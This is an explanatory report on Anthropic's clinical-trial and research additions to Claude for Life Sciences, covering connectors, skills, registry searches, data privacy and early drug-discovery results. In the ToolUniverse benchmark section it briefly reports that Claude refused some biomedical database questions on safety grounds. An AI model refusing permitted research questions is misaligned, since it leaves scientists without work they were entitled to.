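# Claude for Life Sciences: The January 2026 Expansion to Clinical Trials and Regulatory Work

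## What Anthropic added in January 2026, and the stages of drug development it covers

Claude for Life Sciences is a set of tools that adapts Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for biologists and drug companies. Anthropic launched it in October 2025, mainly for laboratory research. On 11 January 2026, the company extended it to two later stages of drug development: running clinical trials, which test a drug in people, and preparing documents for the regulators who decide whether the drug can be sold. Anthropic added seven links to outside databases and programs and five packaged workflows, which it said could be used to draft trial plans, track enrolment during trials, and prepare regulatory submissions. In the same announcement, it introduced Claude for Healthcare, a separate set of tools that hospitals and insurers can use for work such as medical coding and treatment approvals.

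The January 2026 release expanded what Claude can look up and the procedures it can follow, without changing the model itself. "These are not new models or even new products," Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*, a report on the launch. He described the release as a coherent set of connections to tools that professionals already use every day. Judging the expansion therefore takes some knowledge of drug developers' work.

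### How a drug gets from the laboratory to the market

Drug development starts with discovery. Researchers pick a target, usually a molecule in the body that a disease depends on, and screen compounds for any that act on it. Thousands of compounds may be candidates, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, and early testing leaves only a small number. Those go on to preclinical testing in laboratory dishes and in animals. Companies generally use at least two species, one of them a rodent, because a drug may affect species differently. The animal tests measure how much of the drug enters the blood, how the body breaks it down and excretes it, and how toxic it is. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* puts discovery at about six years and preclinical work at two to three.

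Before anyone takes the drug in a US trial, the sponsor must file an Investigational New Drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that authorises trials of new drugs and approves them for sale. The sponsor is the company or institution that starts the trial and is legally responsible for it. Technically, an IND is a request for an exemption from the federal law against shipping a drug across state lines without an approved marketing application. A sponsor needs the exemption because it will probably want to send its drug to doctors in many states. According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the file must cover the animal results, the drug's manufacture, the plans for the proposed trials, and the qualifications of the doctors who will oversee them.

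The sponsor then waits 30 calendar days while FDA staff check whether the trial would put participants at unreasonable risk. If the agency believes it would, or cannot rule that out, it can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. Holds are rare, and more often the reviewers send comments on the design and let the sponsor go ahead.

Drugs are tested in people in three main phases. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the general public, gives rounded figures for each. In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug over several months so that researchers can learn how much of it the body tolerates. About 70% of drugs go on to Phase 2, which enrols up to several hundred patients for several months to two years. This phase adds safety data and helps researchers design the next trial, but it is usually too small to show whether the drug works, and only about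 a third of drugs get past it. In Phase 3, researchers must show that the drug works in a trial of 300 to 3,000 patients lasting one to four years, and 25% to 30% of drugs move on from there. Together, these rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

A sponsor whose drug succeeds files a marketing application, which for most conventional drugs is a New Drug Application. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, it has as many as 15 sections and covers everything the sponsor has learned about the drug, from the animal studies onwards. It includes the clinical study reports, each a full account of one finished trial. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in ten months and a priority review, for drugs that offer a major advance, in six.

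### Who does the work, and where time is lost

Most sponsors rely on hospitals and clinics, which the industry calls sites, to treat patients. At each site an investigator, usually a physician, oversees how the drug is given. Many sponsors also pay a contract research organisation to run the trial, which can include choosing sites, tracking enrolment and handling paperwork. One such company, the Dublin firm ICON, employed about 40,200 people across 55 countries in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (2026).

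An ethics board, known in the US as an institutional review board, protects the participants. It has at least five members, including experts and lay people, and makes sure that participants understand the trial and consent in writing before they join. The FDA oversees both the boards and the sponsors.

All of these parties work from one document, the trial protocol. It specifies who may take part, how many participants the trial needs, how the drug is given and at what dose, whether there is a control group, what the investigators measure and when, and how the statisticians will analyse the results. It also names the endpoints, which are the outcomes used to judge the treatment; the primary endpoint determines the main result. The sponsor writes the protocol or pays someone to write it, the FDA receives it with the IND, the ethics board reviews it, and the sites carry it out. A mistake in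 it is therefore expensive. Sponsors routinely amend protocols, and each amendment can send a trial back to the ethics boards.

Enrolling patients also takes a lot of time. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in Ireland, the UK and northern Europe, said in July 2026 that enrolment causes delays in up to 80% of trials. White was announcing a deal to sell Claude to ICON, and the figure is a maximum rather than an average, but few people in the industry would dispute that recruitment is slow. Checking a protocol against regulatory guidance can take weeks and several specialist reviewers, according to Anthropic's *The Enterprise AI Transformation Guide for Life Sciences*, a 2026 sales guide. The guide also says that a single clinical study report at the drug maker Novo Nordisk used to take months, with staff writers finishing 2.3 reports a year on average.

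Software can shorten some of these delays more than others. Producing first drafts faster can reduce the wait before a trial starts or after it ends. Better information about sites may speed up recruitment, if the sponsor acts on it. Neither can shorten the months patients have to take a drug before anyone knows whether it works, which make up much of the four to seven years that The Scientist gives for the three phases.

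### Connectors, the Model Context Protocol and Agent Skills

A connector is a link that lets Claude query an outside database or program during a conversation. For instance, someone who has connected Google Drive can ask about last year's budget, and Claude will search the files there and read the right one. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude inherits the user's permissions in the connected service, so it can't open a file that the user can't open. Some connectors can only read data, while others can also make changes, such as sending a message.

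Connectors run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Connectors overview* describes as an open standard the company created. Elsewhere, Anthropic compares MCP to a USB-C port, since one kind of plug fits many devices. The owner of a database sets up a program called an MCP server, which gives Claude a list of named tools. A server for a company's bug tracker might have one tool for searching reports and another for filing them. Claude picks a tool, fills in the search terms, and gets back text it can use in its answer. Because the standard is open, the owner can build the server once and let other companies' AI programs use it too.

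An Agent Skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and templates that Claude loads for a particular task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* includes the example of a company's brand guidelines. The folder might hold rules on colours and fonts, along with a blank slide deck, and Claude would open it only for relevant tasks, such as making a presentation. A skill can include code for steps where a conventional program is more reliable than a language model writing out the answer word by word.

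Drafting a trial protocol requires both a connector and a skill. The connector supplies information, in this case the records of comparable trials, and the skill supplies a method for turning them into a document with the right sections.

### What was already there in October 2025

*Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) dates the first launch to 20 October 2025. The launch included six scientific connectors, described in Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude for Life Sciences*. Benchling holds a laboratory's experiments and notebooks. 10x Genomics provides analysis of single-cell data, which show gene activity in individual cells. PubMed and Wiley's Scholar Gateway give access to research articles, Synapse.org to shared biomedical datasets, and BioRender to a library of scientific illustrations. The launch also included one skill, which checks the quality of single-cell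 data and filters out unusable cells before analysis.

These are all research tools, and Anthropic later described the first release as one for preclinical work. But in October it also listed clinical coordinators and regulatory affairs managers as intended users, and wrote that Claude could "draft and review regulatory submissions" and prepare study protocols and consent documents. Its stated goal was to support the whole process from early discovery to commercialisation.

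The connectors fell short of that goal. None of the six linked to a trial registry or trial management system, though PubMed does include published clinical studies. Regulatory writers could give Claude access to company files through general-purpose connectors such as Microsoft SharePoint, but otherwise had to rely on the model's general reading and writing skills. In January, Anthropic added some of the missing tools for the goal it had already announced.

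### The twelve additions

The table below lists each addition with the stage of drug development it mainly serves. Several are useful at more than one stage. For example, a preprint can inform a laboratory experiment or the design of a trial.

| Addition | Kind | What it offers | Main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medidata | Connector | Past enrolment and site performance, from a company that sells clinical trial software | Planning and running trials |
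| ClinicalTrials.gov | Connector | Records from the public US registry of clinical trials | Trial design, choice of sites, recruitment |
| ToolUniverse | Connector | A library of more than 600 scientific tools for testing hypotheses and comparing methods | Discovery and laboratory work |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | Connector | Preprints, papers that usually have not yet gone through peer review | Discovery and laboratory work |
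| Open Targets | Connector | Help in finding and ranking possible drug targets | Discovery |
| ChEMBL | Connector | A database of drugs and other biologically active compounds | Discovery |
| Owkin | Connector | Analysis of tissue images that detects cells and maps tumours | Discovery and later research |
| Scientific problem selection | Skill | A framework for choosing a research question | Before discovery |
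| Instrument data to Allotrope | Skill | Conversion of laboratory instruments' output into a common format | Laboratory work |
| scVI-tools | Skill | Deep-learning analysis of single-cell data | Discovery and laboratory work |
| Nextflow | Skill | Standard processing of genetic sequencing data | Discovery and laboratory work |
| Clinical trial protocol draft | Skill | A first draft of a protocol, with suggested endpoints | From the IND to Phase 3 |

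Only three of the twelve additions are mainly for clinical trials and regulatory work, although Anthropic presented the release as a move into those areas. These are the connectors to Medidata and ClinicalTrials.gov and the protocol skill. The other nine extend the research support that began with the October launch. Anthropic later bundled ten connections and six skills as *Bio Research*, which it describes as preclinical tools for early-stage research, even though the bundle includes the protocol skill and access to trial registries.

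Regulatory work gained the least from the January additions. Anthropic wrote that month that Claude can find gaps in existing regulatory documents, draft replies to an agency's questions and navigate FDA guidelines, but none of the twelve additions is a dedicated tool for any of these jobs. The protocol skill takes FDA guidelines into account, but it produces a plan for a trial that has yet to start, and most of a marketing application consists of other material. For other regulatory work, users still relied on a capable general model and the documents they gave it, roughly as they had in October.

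The trial tools are also geared towards the United States. ClinicalTrials.gov is the American registry, and the announcement mentions the requirements of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, but no regulator in Europe or Asia.

### Who could use it, and why it came out that week

Anthropic made the new connectors and skills available on all of its paid plans: Pro and Max for individuals, and Team and Enterprise for organisations. From the first day, any paid user could search ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, through Claude, but only customers who already subscribed to Medidata's Study Feasibility product could use its records to see how quickly a given hospital had enrolled patients in the past. By December 2026, users of the free version of Claude could add connectors too.

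Anthropic announced the expansion as the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference, an annual meeting of the industry and its investors, was opening in San Francisco. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Health for consumers and OpenAI for Healthcare for organisations the week before. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, attributed the timing to competition among AI companies for lucrative industries. Anthropic followed up on 12 January with a livestream for executives.

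Anthropic showed reporters a video in which Claude helps design a Phase 2 trial of a fictional drug for Parkinson's disease. Kahn reported that drafting took about an hour, compared with the usual many days. A vendor's demonstration with a made-up drug is weak evidence of time saved, because it leaves out the checking. Buntz (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools* that, according to the demonstration materials themselves, a biostatistician, clinical experts, an ethics board and lawyers must approve any such protocol before use.

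Anthropic then expanded its work in both early research and clinical trials. On 30 June 2026 it released Claude Science, an application for researchers with more than 60 skills and connectors. Nearly all of the named ones are for fields such as genomics and protein structure. The agreement with ICON followed four weeks later and covers protocol design, site selection and the early detection of enrolment problems. The Next Web contrasted the agreement with a year in which Anthropic had spent mostly on discovery, including $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten staff. White explained the agreement by saying that the barrier to getting medicines to patients faster is far too often "operational, not scientific".

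## How Claude queries the ClinicalTrials.gov registry

Sponsors planning a trial usually start by looking at what others have tried. Much of that history is on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. Devarajan's *ClinicalTrials.gov Meets Claude*, an article from a training company, reports that the registry covers more than 500,000 trials in 221 countries and territories. Sponsors fill in the records themselves, and each record has an identifier that begins with NCT.

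The AI consultancy deepsense.ai, which Anthropic named among its partners in January, built the ClinicalTrials.gov connector and several others, according to its *MCP Connectors for Healthcare and Life Sciences Data Sources*. The connector's server address is on deepsense.ai's domain, so every search passes through the company's system before reaching the registry.

### From the question to the answer

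Suppose a user asks which Phase 2 Parkinson's disease trials are recruiting in Boston. The Claude app first requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns six. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), each tool has a plain-language description and a schema defining the inputs it accepts.

Claude compares the question with the tool descriptions and picks a tool, in this case `search_trials`. It then writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and a value, called an argument, for each input it uses. Here the arguments include Parkinson's disease as the condition and Boston as the location. The arguments matter because the server searches for exactly what Claude wrote, even if the user meant something else.

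The app sends Claude's call to the server because the model can't contact the server itself. If the settings require it, the app asks for the user's approval first. The server translates the call into a query for the registry's API, the interface other programs use to search ClinicalTrials.gov. The registry returns the results in JSON, a format that labels each item of data. Some fields, such as the type of intervention, can only hold values from a fixed list, according to the National Library of Medicine. The server returns the matching trials to the app, which adds them to the conversation, and Claude writes its answer from that text. If Claude needs more detail, it makes another call.

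Claude sometimes answers without querying the registry. Anthropic's developer guide *MCP connector* explains that Claude uses a tool when a request matches the tool's description, but answers general questions about a connected service directly. Claude might treat "What endpoints do Parkinson's trials use?" as either kind of request. If it answers from its training, the trials it mentions may be out of date or invented, and the answer will look much like one based on a search. It is safer to ask explicitly for a registry search and then check that one took place. In Claude Science, where the connector also works, queries appear in the conversation as steps that the user can expand, according to Anthropic's *Connectors and skills*.

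### The six tools

The connector has six tools, all read-only. Its page in Anthropic's directory, *Clinical Trials*, lists them by name. The table below draws on deepsense.ai's guide, *Clinical Trials Connector*, and on Pluto Security's *Clinical Trials* (2026), an automated risk assessment.

| Tool | What it takes | What it returns | A planning question it can help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_trials` | Condition, treatment, location, sponsor, status or phase | A list of trials with their NCT numbers, and the total number of matches | Has anyone tried this before? |
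| `get_trial_details` | One NCT number | The full record, including eligibility criteria, design, endpoints, sites and any posted results | How did an earlier trial do it? |
| `search_by_eligibility` | Condition, age, sex, location and keywords | Trials whose criteria fit that patient | Which trials would compete with ours for patients? |
| `analyze_endpoints` | One NCT number, or a disease area | One trial's endpoints, or the most common ones in the field and when investigators measure them | What should we measure, and when? |
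| `search_investigators` | Disease area, location, or the name of a person or institution | Investigators with their roles, institutions and past trials | Who near this city has run a trial like ours? |
| `search_by_sponsor` | Company or institution, with optional condition and phase | That sponsor's trials and their status | What are our competitors testing? |

The guide suggests asking `get_trial_details` for a trial's "full protocol", but a registry record only summarises the protocol and leaves out most of the instructions that sites follow.

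The eligibility search is mainly for matching patients to trials. The guide's example is a 62-year-old woman in New York with metastatic breast cancer. Age and sex have their own fields in a record, so a program can filter on them reliably. Most other criteria are free text. Devarajan gives "BRCA mutation" as a sample keyword. The search covers both inclusion and exclusion criteria, so someone has to read the criteria for each match to find out whether the trial requires the mutation or bars people who have it.

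`search_investigators` can show that a doctor has run six diabetes trials, but not how quickly patients joined them. Sponsors need private data, such as Medidata's, to find that out.

`analyze_endpoints` saves the most work, but its answers are the hardest to check. The registry can count how often a value appears in a field across all trials, but not for a single disease, according to Zitnik Lab's *Clinicaltrials Gov Tools*, which documents another set of tools for the same registry. To find the most common endpoints in Parkinson's disease, a program therefore has to download a set of Parkinson's trials and count the endpoints itself. The result depends on which trials it downloads, and deepsense.ai's guide doesn't explain how the tool chooses them.

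### An example: primary endpoints in Parkinson's disease

The fictional drug in Anthropic's launch video was for Parkinson's disease. A team planning a real Phase 2 trial in that disease would want to know which primary endpoints earlier trials used, and Claude might start with a broad search. The public guide doesn't list the exact input names, so the calls below use the names from Anthropic's *Clinical Trial Protocol Skill*, which describes a very similar search tool.

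```json
{
  "name": "search_trials",
  "input": {
    "condition": "Parkinson's disease",
    "phase": "2",
    "status": "all",
    "max_results": 100
  }
}
```

The third input, status, is easy to get wrong because the tool that the skill describes defaults to "recruiting". That setting would leave out every finished trial, and the team is mostly looking for those. The tool also returns 25 trials by default and 100 at most. The connector's defaults may differ, so it's worth asking Claude which settings it used.

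Claude then reads through the list and asks for the full record of any trial that looks relevant:

```json
{
  "name": "get_trial_details",
  "input": { "nct_id": "NCT03100149" }
}
```

That number belongs to PASADENA, Roche's Phase 2 trial of the antibody prasinezumab in people with early Parkinson's disease. Its primary endpoint was the change over 52 weeks in combined score on the first three parts of the MDS-UPDRS, the standard rating scale for the disease. Those parts cover non-motor symptoms, movement in daily life, and an examiner's assessment of movement. The examiner's assessment alone was a secondary endpoint.

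A summary can easily lose this detail. If Claude reports that PASADENA used "the MDS-UPDRS at one year", the answer is true but omits which parts to add up. If it gives the examiner's score as the primary endpoint, the answer is wrong, even though that score appears in the record. The team's statisticians could then calculate the size of the new trial from the wrong measure. A team member can open the record on ClinicalTrials.gov and compare the primary outcome, including its time frame, with Claude's version. This takes a few minutes per trial, which is manageable for the five or ten that will influence the design.

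For an overview, the team could run `analyze_endpoints` on the whole disease area. They would need to interpret the counts carefully, since sponsors describe the same measure in different words and a program may count the variants separately. Popularity is also a weak reason to choose an endpoint, because investigators may have used it in many failed trials and the FDA may want a different one.

### Incomplete searches and incomplete records

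Small changes in wording can greatly change a search's results. Zitnik Lab gives an example in which an exact phrase matches no studies, while a looser search for the same words finds 251. A loose search can also return too many studies, including irrelevant ones. In a sample exchange in Glama's *ClinicalTrials.gov MCP Server*, which documents a different server for the registry, a search for "cancer immunotherapy" matches 7,659 studies, and one of the first five is a trial of a yeast extract for warts. Neither example involves deepsense.ai's connector, but the connector searches the same registry, so its users should expect similar problems. Repeating a search with the disease's other names, or with both a drug's brand name and its laboratory code, is an easy precaution.

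With a limit of 100 results, one call would cover about 1% of those 7,659 studies. These might not be the best matches, because the registry's API doesn't sort results unless the query specifies an order, according to Microsoft's *Clinical Trials (Independent Publisher) (Preview)*. Anthropic also limits each tool result to 25,000 tokens (word fragments), or somewhat under 20,000 English words. Claude can therefore write a confident paragraph about "trials in this field" after seeing very few of them. Users can check this by asking how many trials matched and how many of those Claude read.

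A search can only find what sponsors have entered. Many trials outside the United States are not on ClinicalTrials.gov. Trial status and site details can be weeks out of date, according to the documentation for another registry server on Glama. Sponsors can also revise endpoints after a trial has begun, so the current record may not match the original plan.

Missing results are probably the biggest gap. About 60% of completed trials have no posted results, according to the same documentation, but it gives no source, so the figure is only a rough indication. The figure also doesn't measure how many sponsors break the rules, because US law exempts some trials, including Phase 1 trials, from reporting results.

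Missing results matter more for some questions than others. Sponsors enter the primary endpoint when they register a trial, so a team can usually look it up even if the results never appear. Estimating how well a type of drug works is much riskier. If disappointing trials are less likely to have posted results, the results Claude can read will make the drug look better than it is. Searching published papers won't fully correct for that, because journals are also less likely to publish disappointing trials.

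### Who can see a confidential query

Searches can reveal a company's plans. A search for "Parkinson's disease, Phase 2" reveals almost nothing, but a competitor could learn a good deal about an unannounced trial from a series of searches that combines a rare mutation, an unusual type of drug and three particular cities.

Anthropic receives the whole conversation, as it does in any chat with Claude, but the connector's server receives less. CloudBees' *Understanding MCP privacy and data handling* explains that the software company's own server receives the contents of each tool call but not the surrounding conversation, though a call may include text from the conversation if the AI puts it there. The same is true of deepsense.ai's server. A user who pastes in a confidential drug profile and asks for similar trials is relying on Claude to choose search terms that don't disclose too much.

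Anthropic logs the inputs and outputs of each tool call. It doesn't train models on this data from Team and Enterprise customers, and it trains on data from individual subscribers only if they have opted in. Companies that build their own software on Claude can connect its API to MCP servers, but Anthropic's zero-data-retention agreements don't cover that feature.

It is less clear what data deepsense.ai keeps. Its guide to the connector doesn't mention logging or privacy. Its support page, *Troubleshooting and Support*, asks people who report a problem for the request's ID, date and time, which suggests that the company can trace individual requests. Anthropic doesn't run the servers behind outside developers' connectors or control how those developers handle data. Pluto Security advises treating anything that goes into the connector as if the user had sent it directly to the outside company.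 That seems right, and a sponsor with confidential information should get deepsense.ai's terms in writing before using the connector.

Pluto Security's listing and PromptArmor's *Clinical Trials Connector Risk* both name Anthropic as the connector's publisher. A compliance officer who relied on either could approach the wrong company and conclude that the sponsor's contract with Anthropic covers everything.

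According to Anthropic, users can limit what they send by switching a connector off for a single conversation, blocking individual tools, or having Claude ask before each call. Asking each time is slower, but it lets the user stop a revealing search. In Team and Enterprise accounts, an owner normally has to add the connector before colleagues can use it. Because the registry is public, a sponsor with programmers can also avoid deepsense.ai by writing a small server that runs on the company's own computers and queries the registry directly. Anthropic would still receive the conversation, and the registry would still receive the search.

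The tools can also change. On the page for another connector that searches trials, Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and "cannot verify that they will work as intended or that they won't change". Anthropic tests the tools of connectors labeled "Verified" in its directory, but this isn't a security audit, and the developer can alter the tools afterwards. Since September 2026, companies that use Claude through the API have been able to lock the list of tools Claude receives. This keeps the names and descriptions constant, but the developer can still change the code that runs on the server.

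## New tools for biological research and drug discovery

Nine of the twelve January additions are for research that usually comes before clinical trials: choosing a drug target, finding compounds that act on it, and interpreting laboratory data. Five of them are connectors and four are skills.

### Databases, preprints and tissue images

The Open Targets connector helps users choose a drug target. The Open Targets Platform combines public data on genes, diseases and drugs, and scores how strongly the evidence links each target to each disease. Much of that evidence is genetic, including genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA to find variants more common among those with a disease. According to Anthropic's *Using the Open Targets Connector in Claude*, the connector has read-only access to all the platform's sources. If a user asks for the top five targets in Alzheimer's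 disease, Claude gets a ranked list with an overall score for each target and a breakdown by type of evidence. The user can then ask which genetic studies support a particular gene, or whether drugs that act on it have known safety problems.

Claude can use the compound database ChEMBL to look up which compounds researchers have tested against a given target and how strongly each one acted. A common measure is the inhibition constant, or Ki; a lower Ki means the compound binds more tightly. ChEMBL also supports searches for compounds with a similar structure. Its measurements come from many laboratories with different test methods, so two figures for the same compound can differ.

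The bioRxiv and medRxiv connector searches biology and health research preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. Claude may summarise them in the same tone as published papers, so it's worth asking which sources are preprints and whether a later version exists.

Owkin's connector runs an analysis instead of looking up records. A cancer researcher might use its Pathology Explorer, which examines images of tissue, to find out whether immune cells have entered a tumour or stayed at its edge. The result is an estimate, and Claude may not detect cells that the software has mislabelled. Anthropic gave no error rate when it announced the connector, so a pathologist should check a sample of the images before anyone relies on the counts.

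### ToolUniverse

ToolUniverse provides access to a library of scientific tools through one connector. It comes from the Harvard laboratory that also documented the alternative set of registry tools mentioned in the previous section. *Democratizing AI scientists using ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes its two basic operations. Find Tool takes a plain-language description of what is needed and returns matching tools. Call Tool runs one of them and returns the result. A model can therefore start with the definitions of these two operations and look up other tools as needed.

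The system has six components. The Tool Finder searches for tools by keyword, by similarity of meaning, or by having a language model read their descriptions. The Tool Caller checks the inputs, runs the tool and returns an error message if something fails. The Tool Manager adds new tools, and the Tool Composer joins existing ones into longer workflows. The Tool Discoverer writes the code for a new tool from a description, and the Tool Optimizer tests tools and rewrites unclear descriptions. Human experts review every tool before it enters the library. For a tool that queries an official database, they check that it returns the same records as the original source, but do not recheck those records.

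The library had grown from more than 600 tools to 2,777 by July 2026. The tools are less varied than that total suggests, because 2,421 of them give access to datasets and many query the same ones. Two of the paper's worked examples alone use eight different tools for Open Targets. Another 89 tools run machine-learning models, which can predict things like a compound's toxicity.

Gao and colleagues tested whether ToolUniverse improves an AI agent's answers by running the same agent with and without it on 60 questions about biomedical databases and 70 about DNA and protein sequences. They also compared the scores with those of Biomni, an agent that other researchers built for biomedical work.

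| Agent | Database questions, without and with ToolUniverse | Sequence questions, without and with ToolUniverse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.7% and 78.3% | 94.3% and 99.5% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 | 81.1% and 92.8% | 91.4% and 96.2% |
| Biomni, which did not use ToolUniverse | 74.4% | 81.9% |

The library helped most with the database questions, where the agent had to look something up. With the library, Claude answered 13 more of these 60 questions correctly. The test was small and run by the library's own developers, but the comparison is fair, and models from two companies improved. Claude refused some questions on safety grounds, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so part of its gap with Codex may reflect caution rather than ability.

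Deciding how to analyse data is harder than looking up a fact. In another example, a model used ToolUniverse to analyse side effects in a trial of the BCG tuberculosis vaccine among healthcare workers. Vaccinated participants had higher odds of a more severe side effect (odds ratio 1.53). But the analysis covered only the 791 participants with at least one recorded adverse event, so it couldn't show whether vaccination made adverse events more common. Also, if the software treats the vaccinated group as the baseline, the odds ratio becomes 0.65, and a careless reader could conclude that vaccination made side effects milder.

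### From a disease to known compounds

A researcher who starts with a disease would normally get a ranked list of targets from Open Targets, pick one, find the drugs that act on it, and look up their measured activity in ChEMBL. Gao and colleagues follow most of these steps for autism. They start with a target already chosen, the receptor for the hormone oxytocin, because some scientists think activating it could improve social behaviour. For each step, the table shows what a language model found through ToolUniverse and an error that could carry over to the next step.

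| Step | Output | Error that could pass to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the target's diseases in Open Targets | 393 associations, including one with autism | Taking an association as proof that a drug would help |
| Find drugs that act on the target | Nine drugs, three of them approved: oxytocin, atosiban and carbetocin | Assuming that a drug approved for use in childbirth would also work in autism |
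| Look up how the drugs act | Oxytocin activates the receptor and atosiban blocks it | Skipping this step and keeping drugs with the wrong effect |
| Look up measured activity in ChEMBL | Compounds that bind very tightly, with a Ki as low as 3.2 nanomolar | Taking tight binding as evidence of the right effect |
| Predict whether a compound reaches the brain | A score of 0.93 for nolasiban, a drug that has reached Phase 3 | Treating a prediction as a measurement |

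Nolasiban, the drug at the end of this chain, blocks the receptor, but the hypothesis calls for activating it. It otherwise looks like a good candidate because it acts on the right receptor, has already been through trials for another use, and probably enters the brain. The problem doesn't show up in the binding data, because a blocker and an activator can bind equally tightly. A model that skipped the third step would miss this mismatch and keep collecting accurate evidence in the drug's favor.

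In this case the model identified the mismatch. It described the compound researchers would need, which would enter the brain and activate the oxytocin receptor without affecting the closely related vasopressin receptors. It also found that the clinical evidence for the idea is mixed. No oxytocin product is approved for the core social symptoms of autism, and in one trial nearly half of the participants met the criteria for responding to a placebo.

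The same mistake about direction can happen at the first step. Another example in the paper is *BLM*, a gene that helps cells repair their DNA. People who lack a working copy are more likely to get cancer, and blocking the gene's product could cause similar damage. But Open Targets links the gene to 464 diseases, including many cancers, so someone who saw only the scores might want to block it. Only 7.5% of 1,258 cancer cell lines depended on the gene, so blocking it might be useful in only a few types of tumour.

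The model then analyzed ML216, a compound that blocks the BLM protein. Software predicted a high risk of liver injury for ML216 and five similar compounds, which suggests that chemists would have to change the core of the molecule. The five compounds were 72% to 78% similar to ML216, so ToolUniverse's similarity search would have missed them all at its default threshold of 80%.

Researchers can guard against errors of direction by writing down, before they search, whether the drug should activate or block its target, and then checking the mechanism of every compound Claude suggests. Checking a shortlist is quick and costs much less than testing the wrong drug.

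### Skills for choosing a problem and handling data

The scientific problem selection skill is the hardest of the four research skills to evaluate, because it could be years before anyone knows whether its advice on what to work on was good.

The Allotrope skill converts laboratory instrument results, which different manufacturers export in different formats, into a shared standard that other software can read. Claude has to work out which column holds which measurement and in what unit. If it gets a unit wrong, the new file may still meet the standard, so someone should compare a few values with the instrument's original output.

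The scVI-tools skill helps Claude use an open-source package for analysing single-cell data. The package trains neural networks to summarise each cell's gene activity, which lets researchers group similar cells and combine experiments. Cells processed on different days often look different for technical reasons. The software is designed to remove those differences, but it can also remove real biological ones. If a laboratory processed all its samples from patients on Monday and all those from healthy people on Tuesday, no software can reliably separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the day.

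Nextflow runs a series of programs in a fixed order, for example to turn raw sequencing data into a table of gene activity. With the Nextflow skill, Claude helps set up and launch such a pipeline, and established programs do the calculations. This avoids many of the numerical errors a language model might make, but Claude can still choose an unsuitable setting, such as the wrong version of the reference genome, and the pipeline may then finish without an error message.

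Data with a known answer are a good test of this sort of skill. Gao and colleagues tried one of ToolUniverse's own skills on data from airway cells treated with the steroid dexamethasone. It compared 63,677 genes across eight samples and found 4,028 whose activity had changed, including genes known to respond to steroids. A laboratory could run a similar check on Anthropic's skills before using them on new data.

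### Claude Science

A chain of searches and analyses soon gets messy in a chat window. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the June application brings such work together. Its sources include ChEMBL and the preprint servers. The application has 60-odd skills and connectors, and it can also run specialised models from Nvidia's BioNeMo collection, such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict protein structures. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* points out that the language models are the same ones Anthropic already sold.

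The user gives a question to a coordinating agent, which chooses the tools and can pass parts of the work to other agents, including specialists with their own skills, connectors and instructions. For a large analysis, Claude Science drafts a plan, asks permission to use new computing resources, and submits the job to the laboratory's own cluster or a cloud service. Large datasets can stay on the laboratory's computers, though the application still sends Claude the information needed for each step. A reviewer agent looks for incorrect citations, numbers with no traceable source, and figures that don't match their code.

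Each figure comes with the code and software environment that produced it, a plain-language description and the full message history. In the autism example, a colleague could use such a history to check whether the model had looked up how nolasiban acts. But a reproducible analysis can still be wrong, because one that starts from the wrong target will give the same wrong answer when it is rerun. The reviewer is also an AI agent and may miss the same things the first agent missed.

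Anthropic's examples of early users are encouraging, although the company chose them. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said that his group analysed inherited risk for brain tumours in about a tenth of the usual time. The group validated the results independently, which makes this the strongest example. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used about 20 custom skills to produce about ten long literature reviews, each of which would previously have taken his team up to two years. AI agents checked the citations, and the team is now working with human experts to improve them.

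### Drug discovery results from October 2026

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations. Three of the projects produced new molecules or genetic designs that scientists then tested in the laboratory. All three are preclinical, and the results come from Anthropic's own account. The figures below come from a Chinese news report by 龙, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*.

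Generate Biomedicines is trying to extend CAR-T therapy from blood cancers to solid tumours. The therapy gives a patient's immune cells a gene for a receptor that recognises the cancer. Six scientists used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to redesign part of the genetic instructions. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and immune cells that received it made about ten times as many receptors, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the result as a tenfold increase in cell activity, but according to 龙 the tenfold figure refers to the number of receptors.

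Divergence Labs is developing a food allergy drug meant to remove IgE, the antibody that triggers allergic reactions, from immune cells and neutralise it in the blood. Claude turned this goal into detailed plans and generated about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, with little human involvement. Early screening found three designs that bind IgE and 20 that strip it from immune cells, including three that did so better than the existing standard drug. The two groups are candidates for separate parts of the planned drug, and the company still needs a molecule in which both parts work.

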